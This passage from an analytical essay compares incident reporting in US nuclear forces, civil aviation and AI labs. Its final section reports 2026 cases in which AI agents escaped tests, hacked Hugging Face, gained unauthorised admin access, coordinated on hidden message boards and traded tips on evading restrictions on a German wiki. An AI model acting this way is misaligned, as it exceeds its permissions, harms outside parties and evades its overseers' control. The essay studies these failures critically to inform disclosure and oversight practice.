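Wilson also said he had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. He had asked every crew member in the force to disclose any cheating they knew of, and nobody outside Malmstrom had. Journalists at the briefing were sceptical, with some reason, because nobody at Malmstrom had reported the cheating in two years either. Investigators there had found the answers only because they were searching phones for evidence of drugs. Wilson replied that the messages on those phones had not led investigators to any other base.

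### What the reviewers found

In February 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered two reviews of US nuclear forces. Officials led an internal review, whose findings the Pentagon kept secret, and two retired officers, General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey, led an external one. Welch had worked on earlier reviews, and PBS reported that the force had been rated thoroughly professional in 2013, when the cheating was still going on.

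The *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Welch and Harvey, 2014) describes leaders who demanded zero mistakes in every task, "primarily to reduce the risk of external criticism". A whole wing could fail an inspection because one person had a bad day, even if the error was not critical. A senior sergeant told the reviewers that staff spent more time "proving we are doing our job right" than doing the job itself. The reviewers concluded that people in such a culture will almost inevitably avoid a problem until it becomes a major one.

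Headquarters therefore received information that made the units look better than they were. For example, charts showed units as 100 per cent staffed because they counted people regardless of experience. One such unit had only 40 per cent of the experienced technicians it was supposed to have, and filled the remaining positions with apprentices. A commander could flag such a shortage by lowering the unit's official readiness rating, but the reviewers found that commanders were usually "loath to do this".

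The shortages and the inspection rules are well documented. The reviewers' judgement that leaders acted mainly from fear of criticism is based largely on conversations with staff who resented the inspections. It is credible because the reviewers heard similar complaints in both services. Sailors at a Navy reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had also cheated in an exam their promotion depended on.

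### The reforms

The Air Force first marked the monthly tests only as pass or fail, then replaced them with an extra monthly simulator session, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. It also moved $160 million to the missile force and obtained funding for 1,102 more posts in Global Strike Command. Missile and maintenance crews got 95 new trucks to replace vehicles long past retirement age. Hagel also let the Air Force raise the rank of its top nuclear commander from three stars to four to give the post more influence, according to India TV.

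A programme in which junior staff interviewed their colleagues had produced more than 300 recommendations. By early 2015 the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 per cent of them, according to Lowther, who went back to the three bases and interviewed more than 50 people. He was surprised at how quickly things were changing, but he had served on an investigation team and was not a detached observer. Many of the recommendations had already appeared in reports over the previous decade, and some experienced officers told him they expected new leaders to spend the money elsewhere.

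Investigators at Malmstrom found fault with leaders far up the chain of command, but the Air Force punished nobody above wing level, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

### The damaged missile, May 2014

While Welch and Harvey were finishing their review, a maintenance crew damaged a nuclear-armed missile. Late on 16 May 2014 a Minuteman III stopped working during a diagnostic test in its silo near Peetz, Colorado. The next morning, three airmen from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which was responsible for the silo, tried to find the fault. Their team chief did something that the technical instructions did not call for and caused $1.8 million of damage to the missile. The Air Force removed the missile from the silo. It said that nobody was hurt and that the public was never in danger.

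The Air Force has not disclosed what the team chief did, what broke, or whether it classed the event as a "Bent Spear", its code for a significant nuclear weapon incident. Hans Kristensen, the researcher who investigated Thule, thought the repair bill suggested physical damage to the missile, which could have made the event a Bent Spear. Outsiders cannot check his inference, or the assurance about public safety, because the cause is classified.

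Welch and Harvey were examining training, equipment and leadership in this force, but nobody told them about the accident, which happened 16 days before they delivered their report on 2 June. The Associated Press established this in January 2016, after more than a year of questions, in a story that CBS News carried as *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team*. An Air Force spokesman, John Sheets, confirmed that the reviewers had not known. He said the accident "was going through the investigative process" when they visited the missile bases, and declined to say more.

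This explanation is only partly convincing. An unfinished investigation is a good reason not to announce a cause, particularly when the airmen might face discipline. But the reviewers could have been told about the accident without being told its cause. The board that wrote the main accident report did not start work until 25 August, although a separate safety investigation had begun earlier.

No published document shows that anyone withheld the news to protect the Air Force's reputation. The review was nearly over, and the officers dealing with the accident may not have thought of the reviewers. The news probably would not have changed the recommendations, since the reviewers had already found a shortage of experienced staff, but it would have given them a relevant example. The accident board found that the team chief "lacked the necessary proficiency level" to foresee what his actions would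 do, yet the Air Force maintained that he was properly trained for the task. A reviewer who knew of both findings might have asked whether the training was good enough.

The airmen could hardly have hidden a damaged missile from their superiors. They immediately lost their certification to work with nuclear weapons and did not regain it for more than a year. Taking them off the job until they had been retrained was reasonable, but an airman elsewhere who had made a smaller, unnoticed mistake might have taken their decertification as a reason to keep quiet.

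The Air Force says it warned the people who most needed to know, which the Soviet institutes that knew about the fault in the RBMK's control rods did not do. In *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation* (2016), it says it improved the technical instructions, changed the training and told the other missile wings about the conditions that had led to the accident. The statement does not give a date for that warning. Senior Pentagon officials and members of Congress received briefings in December 2015, about 19 months after the accident.

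### The missing accident report

The Air Force's handling of the accident report gives more reason for suspicion. Under its own rules, an accident board should produce a report that can be released to the public. In December 2014 Sheets assured the Associated Press (AP) that this one would be. The following March the Air Force refused the AP's formal request for the report, saying it consisted of "advice, opinions, evaluations or recommendations". Sheets later said that the report was unfinished but would be published, and then that senior officials had decided it was too sensitive. According to the AP's first story, carried by iNFOnews, General Robin Rand, the new head of Global Strike Command, classified the report on 9 November 2015.

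There could be a sound reason for this, because an account of how one wrong action disabled a missile might help a saboteur. But the Air Force had published an embarrassing report on a silo before. In May 2008 a fire broke out in an equipment room at another of F.E. Warren's silos, and nobody noticed for five days. Investigators found that the Air Force had been using duct tape on cables connected to the missile. The public heard nothing about the fire for five months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fire at Minuteman Site*, but the Air Force then released the investigators' findings.

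The 2014 report may have contained more sensitive details than the report on the fire, but the Air Force could probably have removed them and published the rest. Its changing explanations make it hard to tell whether security was the only concern. GAO reported in 2025 that Air Force officials were considering whether to keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, so the lessons will matter for a long time.

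### Closing the inspection results, 2017

For decades the public could find out whether a nuclear unit had passed its inspections. In August 2013 Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection* announced that the wing, based at Malmstrom, had failed one because of "tactical-level errors" in an exercise. The Associated Press later learned through the Freedom of Information Act that the errors were the base security force's failure to quickly retake a silo from mock attackers, as reported in Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014).

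On 10 March 2017 the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their instruction on nuclear inspections so that even a pass or fail result became classified. They did not publish the instruction. According to *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (Aftergood, 2017), the change came to light in June, when an Air Force personnel office told staff to stop mentioning inspection grades in performance reports and award nominations. The Air Force said the purpose was to avoid "revealing potential vulnerabilities to adversary forces".

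This reason has some merit, since terrorists would like to know which base has trouble defending its silos. Hiding good grades along with bad ones also makes sense, because if the Air Force announced only the passes, anyone could work out which units had failed. But a grade alone reveals little, and the Pentagon has never claimed that decades of publishing grades did any harm. Kristensen remarked that the change "sure looks handy" for hiding embarrassing failures.

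The origin of the rule gives his suspicion some support. The Associated Press's stories of 2013 and 2014, which started from inspection grades, helped prompt Hagel's reviews. The secret internal review then recommended restricting the grades, according to several officials cited in a 2017 AP report carried by CBS News. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs said the review had advised the Air Force to "adopt the Navy's policy". This does not prove that the reviewers wanted to avoid more bad publicity, since they may have thought the Navy's stricter rule was better for security.

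The Pentagon could also have argued that publicity itself encouraged concealment. Michael Morgan, a senior official at Global Strike Command, told Lowther that overstretched units had faced "exceptionally difficult inspections with the results being published openly". Keeping grades out of performance reports might also make them matter a little less for promotion. But a commander's superiors would still see the grades, and Welch and Harvey had proposed relieving the pressure directly, by holding fewer inspections and correcting people's errors instead of punishing them. Secrecy mainly kept the results from outsiders. If the 2017 rule had applied four years earlier, reporters would probably not have known to ask why Malmstrom had failed.

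## Confidential reporting in civil aviation

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 with 92 people aboard, was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington. When it was 44 miles away, the controller cleared it to approach the runway but didn't specify an altitude. The crew thought this allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude at which the final approach begins. The captain noticed that his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the way but concluded that the clearance let him go lower. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, and everyone aboard died.

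Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew realised their mistake when they looked at the chart again on the ground. They reported it to the airline through an internal scheme that accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish anyone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) traces what happened to the warning. The airline contacted Dulles tower staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and employs the controllers. The airline's representative then believed that controllers would in future wait until flights were about 30 miles out before clearing them, and would watch them on radar when they had time. Several of the airline's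 other pilots had read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend that the FAA make changes. It sent its own crews a reminder about such clearances, but there was no system for telling TWA's crews.

Nobody had tried to hide this near miss. The crew reported it, the airline investigated it, and the tower heard about it. But the airline treated it as one crew's misreading of a chart. The FAA had reason to suspect a wider problem, because it had told its controllers in December 1970 that some pilots and controllers misunderstood such clearances, but it cancelled that notice the following June. The FAA might therefore have changed nothing even if its headquarters had seen the United report. Still, a bulletin to TWA's pilots would have taken little effort and might have persuaded the captain to trust his chart.

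Other crews had probably kept similar mistakes to themselves. Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses recommended immunity for people who reported them.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report hazards. But it recognised that its power to punish them would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. It therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation and cannot fine or suspend pilots, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

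Separating the two roles matters because learning from mistakes and holding people to account often require reporting systems with opposite designs. Wei and Heim (2025) make this argument in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, based on a comparison of nine industries.

Anyone involved in flying can send NASA a report, online or by post. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid, NASA can alert an organisation with the authority to fix it, without naming anyone. The analysts group reports of the same event and select some for fuller study, and they may telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, and delete their own record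 of those details. NASA adds an anonymous account to a public database and destroys the original report.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and sends NASA a report within ten days. If the FAA later discovers the error, it may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can use the returned strip to prove that she reported it in time. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, or if it showed that she was not competent to fly. She also loses it if the FAA has found her in violation of the rules for anything else in the previous five years. A regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence against anyone.

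Reporting therefore works like insurance. A pilot who thinks the FAA is unlikely to find out may still decide to fill in a form, because doing so takes little effort and could save her licence.

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the scheme began. It averaged about 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, and controllers sent 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

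NASA cannot require anyone to act on an alert, though some recipients do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. Limited staff time has also constrained the scheme. In an old InvestigateWest article, the scheme's director said its funding had been flat since 1997, and NASA was then fully processing only about a fifth of reports.

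### Does reporting make flying safer?

NASA credits the scheme with contributing to several important changes, including a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, and the collision warning system that airliners now carry. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented. American airlines have become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same period, so the trend is weak evidence that the reports made flying safer.

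*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry did, but that near misses they considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

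This result fits Dillon and Tinsley's earlier experiments, in which people judged a lucky escape much as they judged a success. It also fits the United flight of October 1974, which landed normally. The study did not test NASA's scheme, but it suggests that a report of a quiet near miss may achieve little even if the right people read it.

The number of reports is also not a reliable measure of how often something happens, because it depends on people's willingness to report as well as on events. NASA received 39 per cent fewer reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, than in 2019, but this does not mean that each flight was safer. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw a decline in the reports it tracks from a different programme, but cautioned that employees might simply be taking part less, AIN reported. The waiver for pilots who report to NASA also affects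 which errors they report, because they have more reason to seek protection for errors that the FAA might detect than for those nobody else saw.

### The Washington collision, January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

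The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River with a maximum recommended altitude of 200 feet near the airport. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane descending normally to runway 33, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter strayed towards the airport. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

There had been plenty of warnings. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) sets out what people and radar had recorded about encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

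| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 | Airlines and an FAA data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2 | FAA and the programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA and the programme |
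| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 | Everyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 | FAA and the programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 26 | FAA and the programme |

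The number 85 appears twice by coincidence. The total of 15,214 exaggerates the danger, because helicopter pilots there commonly agreed to keep clear of a plane they had in sight, and the radar data do not show when they had done so. But the closest encounters alone averaged 26 a year, while NASA's database gained about one relevant report a year. The database holds only the reports that analysts selected, so NASA may have received more.

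In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time" (FlightGlobal, 2025). The final report shows that the count of 15,214 came from radar, but she was right that the FAA could have used it.

### Why nobody acted on the data

The FAA had access to nearly all of this information, but it did not routinely use the radar data to look for places where aircraft repeatedly came close together. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken the rules and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision, according to the NTSB analysis that Homendy (2026) presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. They did not normally check the voluntary reports, in which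 pilots and controllers described close calls.

Another set of figures left out encounters close to the runway, where Route 4 was most dangerous. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely, but it does not give these instructions below 900 feet. Around Reagan National it gave them 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, which looked reassuring beside the national average of 21.7.

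In 2013, after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area, some of the tower's controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member of the group recalled hearing that this was impossible "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could find no record of the proposal or a reply, so nobody can check whether security was the real reason or how carefully anyone weighed it against the risk of a collision.

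The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would collide. The FAA's chart office refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

The Army knew the least. In the year before the accident, pilots in the helicopter's brigade submitted no hazard reports on any subject. Investigators found little sign that they were afraid to speak up, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports, just as at the Dutch chemical plant. Some pilots probably did not know there was anything to report. Three told investigators they had assumed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of planes. A helicopter could also set off an airliner's collision warning without its own crew knowing, and the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft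 had been causing such warnings, it changed its procedures.

The Army could have found some of the danger without reports from pilots. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 flights along the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. But the Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight recordings for safety. An Army official testified that the Pentagon required a programme to do this but had declined to pay for it.

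Confidentiality also contributed to the problem. The FAA programme in the table pools data from more than 250 organisations, but the Army was not one of them. Members share their data on condition that outsiders see little of it. Even the NTSB needs the programme board's approval to obtain the data after an accident, and separate approval to publish it. These conditions help explain why airlines are willing to share so much, but they also made it harder for outsiders to notice the pattern. They do not excuse the FAA, because it could have studied its own radar records without anyone's permission.

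Controllers at the tower told investigators that they were comfortable filing reports, but some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One specialist waited until her retirement was final before telling investigators that she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices, and that events had gone unreported despite rules requiring it. Even if a reporting scheme protects people who file reports, it may not protect those who keep complaining when no action is taken.

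In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended a public database of close encounters based on objective measurements, which would not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### Could a secret organisation copy the scheme?

Removing names protects an airline pilot because thousands of other people could have written the same report. Protecting someone this way is much harder in a small, secret unit. If someone at Minot had reported that ground staff loaded missiles onto a bomber without noticing the nuclear warheads still on them, commanders could probably have guessed from the details who wrote the report. Removing those details would have protected the writer but made the report less useful.

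Civil aviation also has many operators flying similar aircraft to the same airports, so a warning from one crew can help thousands of others. NASA's analysts receive enough reports to look for patterns. By contrast, NORAD's staff thought its computers generated false warning data only two or three times a year. With so few events, engineers would learn more by investigating each one thoroughly than by collecting short accounts. Frequent reporting would make more sense for everyday maintenance errors, which missile crews and bomber crews at different bases might well share.

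The hardest condition to meet is a trusted recipient. For secret work, the recipient needs clearance to read the reports, but people with clearance often answer to the organisation whose mistakes are being reported. Sandia came fairly close in the 1960s, because its engineers understood the weapons and had no power over the bomber crews' careers. But Sandia had designed parts of those weapons, so it was not neutral about their faults. A government could create a small office with cleared staff, its own budget and no power to discipline anyone. That office could send alerts to other cleared units without publishing them. The public could not tell whether anyone acted on the alerts, however, and the Washington collision shows how easily an organisation can ignore warnings it already has.

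The American armed services have a narrower protection, known as the safety privilege. After a serious aircraft accident, a service normally holds a safety investigation whose only purpose is to prevent a repeat. The investigators can promise witnesses that the service will not release their statements to the public or use the statements to discipline them. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence for disciplinary action, compensation claims and a public account of the accident.

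The Supreme Court upheld part of this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot injured while ejecting from his plane had sued the companies responsible for the equipment, which then requested the confidential witness statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold the statements.

The privilege gives witnesses a good reason to be candid, and safety staff can pass the lessons to other units with the same aircraft. But it mostly helps after an accident that the service already knows about, so it does little to encourage an airman to report a mistake that only he has noticed. He would also have to trust his own service to keep its promise, whereas NASA has no power over the licence of a pilot who reports to it.

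The arrangement also depends on the service publishing the other investigation's results. When the Air Force classified its accident board's report on the Minuteman III damaged in 2014, it withheld the only account that the system was supposed to give the public.

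## AI agent incidents in 2026 and how they became public

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by browsing the web or writing and running software. In 2026, agents got out of their test environments several times and interfered with other people's websites and computers. Most of these agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose models). The industry had no agreed standard for telling the public about such incidents.

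News of the incidents came late for different reasons. In some cases, nobody at the company noticed what its agents were doing. In others, staff noticed, but their warnings did not reach anyone who both understood them and could stop the tests. Unnamed sources have also accused OpenAI of knowing about one incident and choosing to keep quiet. Better monitoring would help companies notice incidents, and clearer lines of responsibility would help warnings reach the right people, but neither would do much to stop a company from concealing an incident it knew about.

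### The warnings at OpenAI, May to July

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, describes what staff had seen before the break-in.

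In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the alert to a hacking test and found agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

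On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI's blog post includes the late-May observation, but the June alert and the advice to continue appear only in the technical report.

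This was mainly a failure to escalate. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue, but an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. The July outage could also look resolved, a reading Dillon and Tinsley would call "resilient", because an alarm had gone off and engineers had repaired the damage.

After the tests resumed, nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents' activity until 19 July. OpenAI has software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

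Hugging Face also had trouble escalating. Its security software detected signs of an attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminological theories to the year's agent incidents.

OpenAI already had a written procedure. By May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting "critical safety incidents". In August the company promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof in the way the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons, but it still depends on a person or program rating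 the alert as severe.

### Disclosure in July and August

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said that it did not yet know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

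OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after recognizing it, which is fast. But by then another company was already investigating and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so discovery was almost certain. OpenAI's speed is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

OpenAI took longer to release the details. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, then asked for the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave a presentation at a security conference on 6 August and published the report on 26 August, five weeks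 after its first announcement. That delay does not seem unreasonable for such a complicated intrusion.

An AI company's reputation can also gain from an incident, unlike that of an air force whose bomb nearly went off. A company that announces that its models can break into other firms is also advertising how capable they are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

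Fear of this criticism can discourage publicity. In another July disclosure, OpenAI described an internal model that behaved so badly that staff took it offline to build new safeguards. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company did not share the post on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion. The newsletter called this worry plausible.

### What the outside investigators could check

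OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved. Their report came out on the same day as OpenAI's. The investigation was limited to seven questions, and OpenAI redacted some figures from the report to protect its intellectual property (METR, 2026).

Congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI on 2 September that the investigators had received only six days of supervised access. They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote a week later that OpenAI had provided data on only one week.

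Even on Casar's more generous account, the investigators could not examine what the internal team saw in late May or how it responded. They were also studying the agents more than the company's staff. The account of who missed which warning therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself, but it reflects badly enough on the company that there is little reason to think OpenAI invented it.

### The German wiki

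On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used it as another message board to trade answers to test questions and advice on avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

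Published counts of the posts differ:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | More than 15,000 edits | The German wiki |
| SiliconANGLE | Roughly 17,000 posts | The German wiki |
| SiliconANGLE | Roughly 18,000 posts | All the sites in the researchers' report |
| The Next Web | Roughly 18,000 posts | The German wiki |
| Blumenthal | Nearly 20,000 posts | The German wiki |

The figures in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) account for most of the other reported figures. The researchers counted about 17,000 posts on the German wiki and about 1,000 on other sites. Reuters' figure is consistent with these counts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* seems to have attributed the total for all sites to one site, and Blumenthal seems to have done the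 same and rounded up.

According to the software developer Simon Willison, the agents made their first test edits on 11 May, on a different wiki. They began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages, and the agents then made backups. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day.

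It therefore seems very likely that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. An address on a company network does not show who was reading or whom they told, but the timing suggests that someone there also stopped the posts. Less than a week later, the on-call staff advised colleagues they could leave the hacking test running despite its message board. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. But anyone who had heard about both message boards would have had reason to suspect a wider problem and take the second one more seriously.

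### Did OpenAI choose to stay silent?

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks before and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Both claims appear in the Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

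Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, goes further, saying that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters describes the dispute as resistance to a wider investigation, which is not quite the same as pressure to keep quiet. A lawyer might oppose widening an investigation because it would create documents that someone could later demand in court, without telling anyone to conceal what they already knew.

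OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial does not cover the executives' conduct or the disclosure of the incident.

The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and explained why it had not announced it. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question", and had reported it in research publications, including the documents it issues with new models. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach differently because that was a security incident affecting two companies. OpenAI did not immediately answer when asked what it had known about the wiki or why it had waited, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*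 (2026).

This explanation has some merit. OpenAI had published examples of similar misbehaviour, and posts on a disused wiki did far less damage than a break-in. The Next Web considers the distinction real. It points out that the wiki incident does not clearly fall under the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed, which sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm.

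But by calling the incident research, OpenAI also put it in a category with no deadline and no duty to tell the wiki's owner. Air traffic controllers had similarly "defined away" the near miss over La Guardia because it did not count as an operational error. The wiki's moderator was left to clean up the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought the agents' tampering amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. In early September OpenAI was still notifying people its models had affected in ways it considered less significant.

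After the Hugging Face incident, Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. In a footnote to its 31 August reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but did not describe them or say how many there were. The footnote may refer to the wiki, the message board on OpenAI's own systems, or both. If Reuters' sources are right, officials already knew about the wiki when OpenAI replied.

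The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI had told a regulator without telling the public or Congress. A later arrival would make OpenAI's explanation look weaker.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it withheld the incident from the public, but its motive is less certain. It may have regarded the posts as material for a future research paper, or it may have wanted to avoid a second scandal in the same summer. Different people at the company may also have had different motives. In any case, the chance of discovery must have looked low, since hardly anybody read the wiki.

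### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of earlier cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the procedure works.

Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice while it investigates, but it may delay the details for security or legal reasons, or because it has agreed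 to let others fix a weakness first.

If the team that saw the message board in late May had flagged it on 26 May, and the reviewers had put it on the 12-day track, OpenAI would have published a report by about 11 June, assuming the 12 days ran from the date of the flag. That was a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Publication alone would not have prevented the break-in, but leaders would probably have read the report before its release, and the people handling the July outage would then have known what they were dealing with.

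The wiki incident would probably have gone on the slower track, because it involved other people's websites. The deadlines are looser for incidents that affected outsiders, who have the most reason to want to know, than for those that stayed inside OpenAI. Some delay makes sense when a company needs time to fix a weakness in its system before others read about it, but that reason hardly applies to a wiki that anyone could edit.

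The greater difficulty is that OpenAI itself decides which incidents are significant enough to disclose. The company says that it favours transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and an employee whose colleagues decide against disclosure can appeal to senior leaders. But those leaders also have to protect the company's reputation, and Fried and Sabin mention no appeal to anyone outside. The military committees that reviewed nuclear weapons had much the same conflict of interest. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said he hoped the framework would help inform shared standards and regulations, and the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

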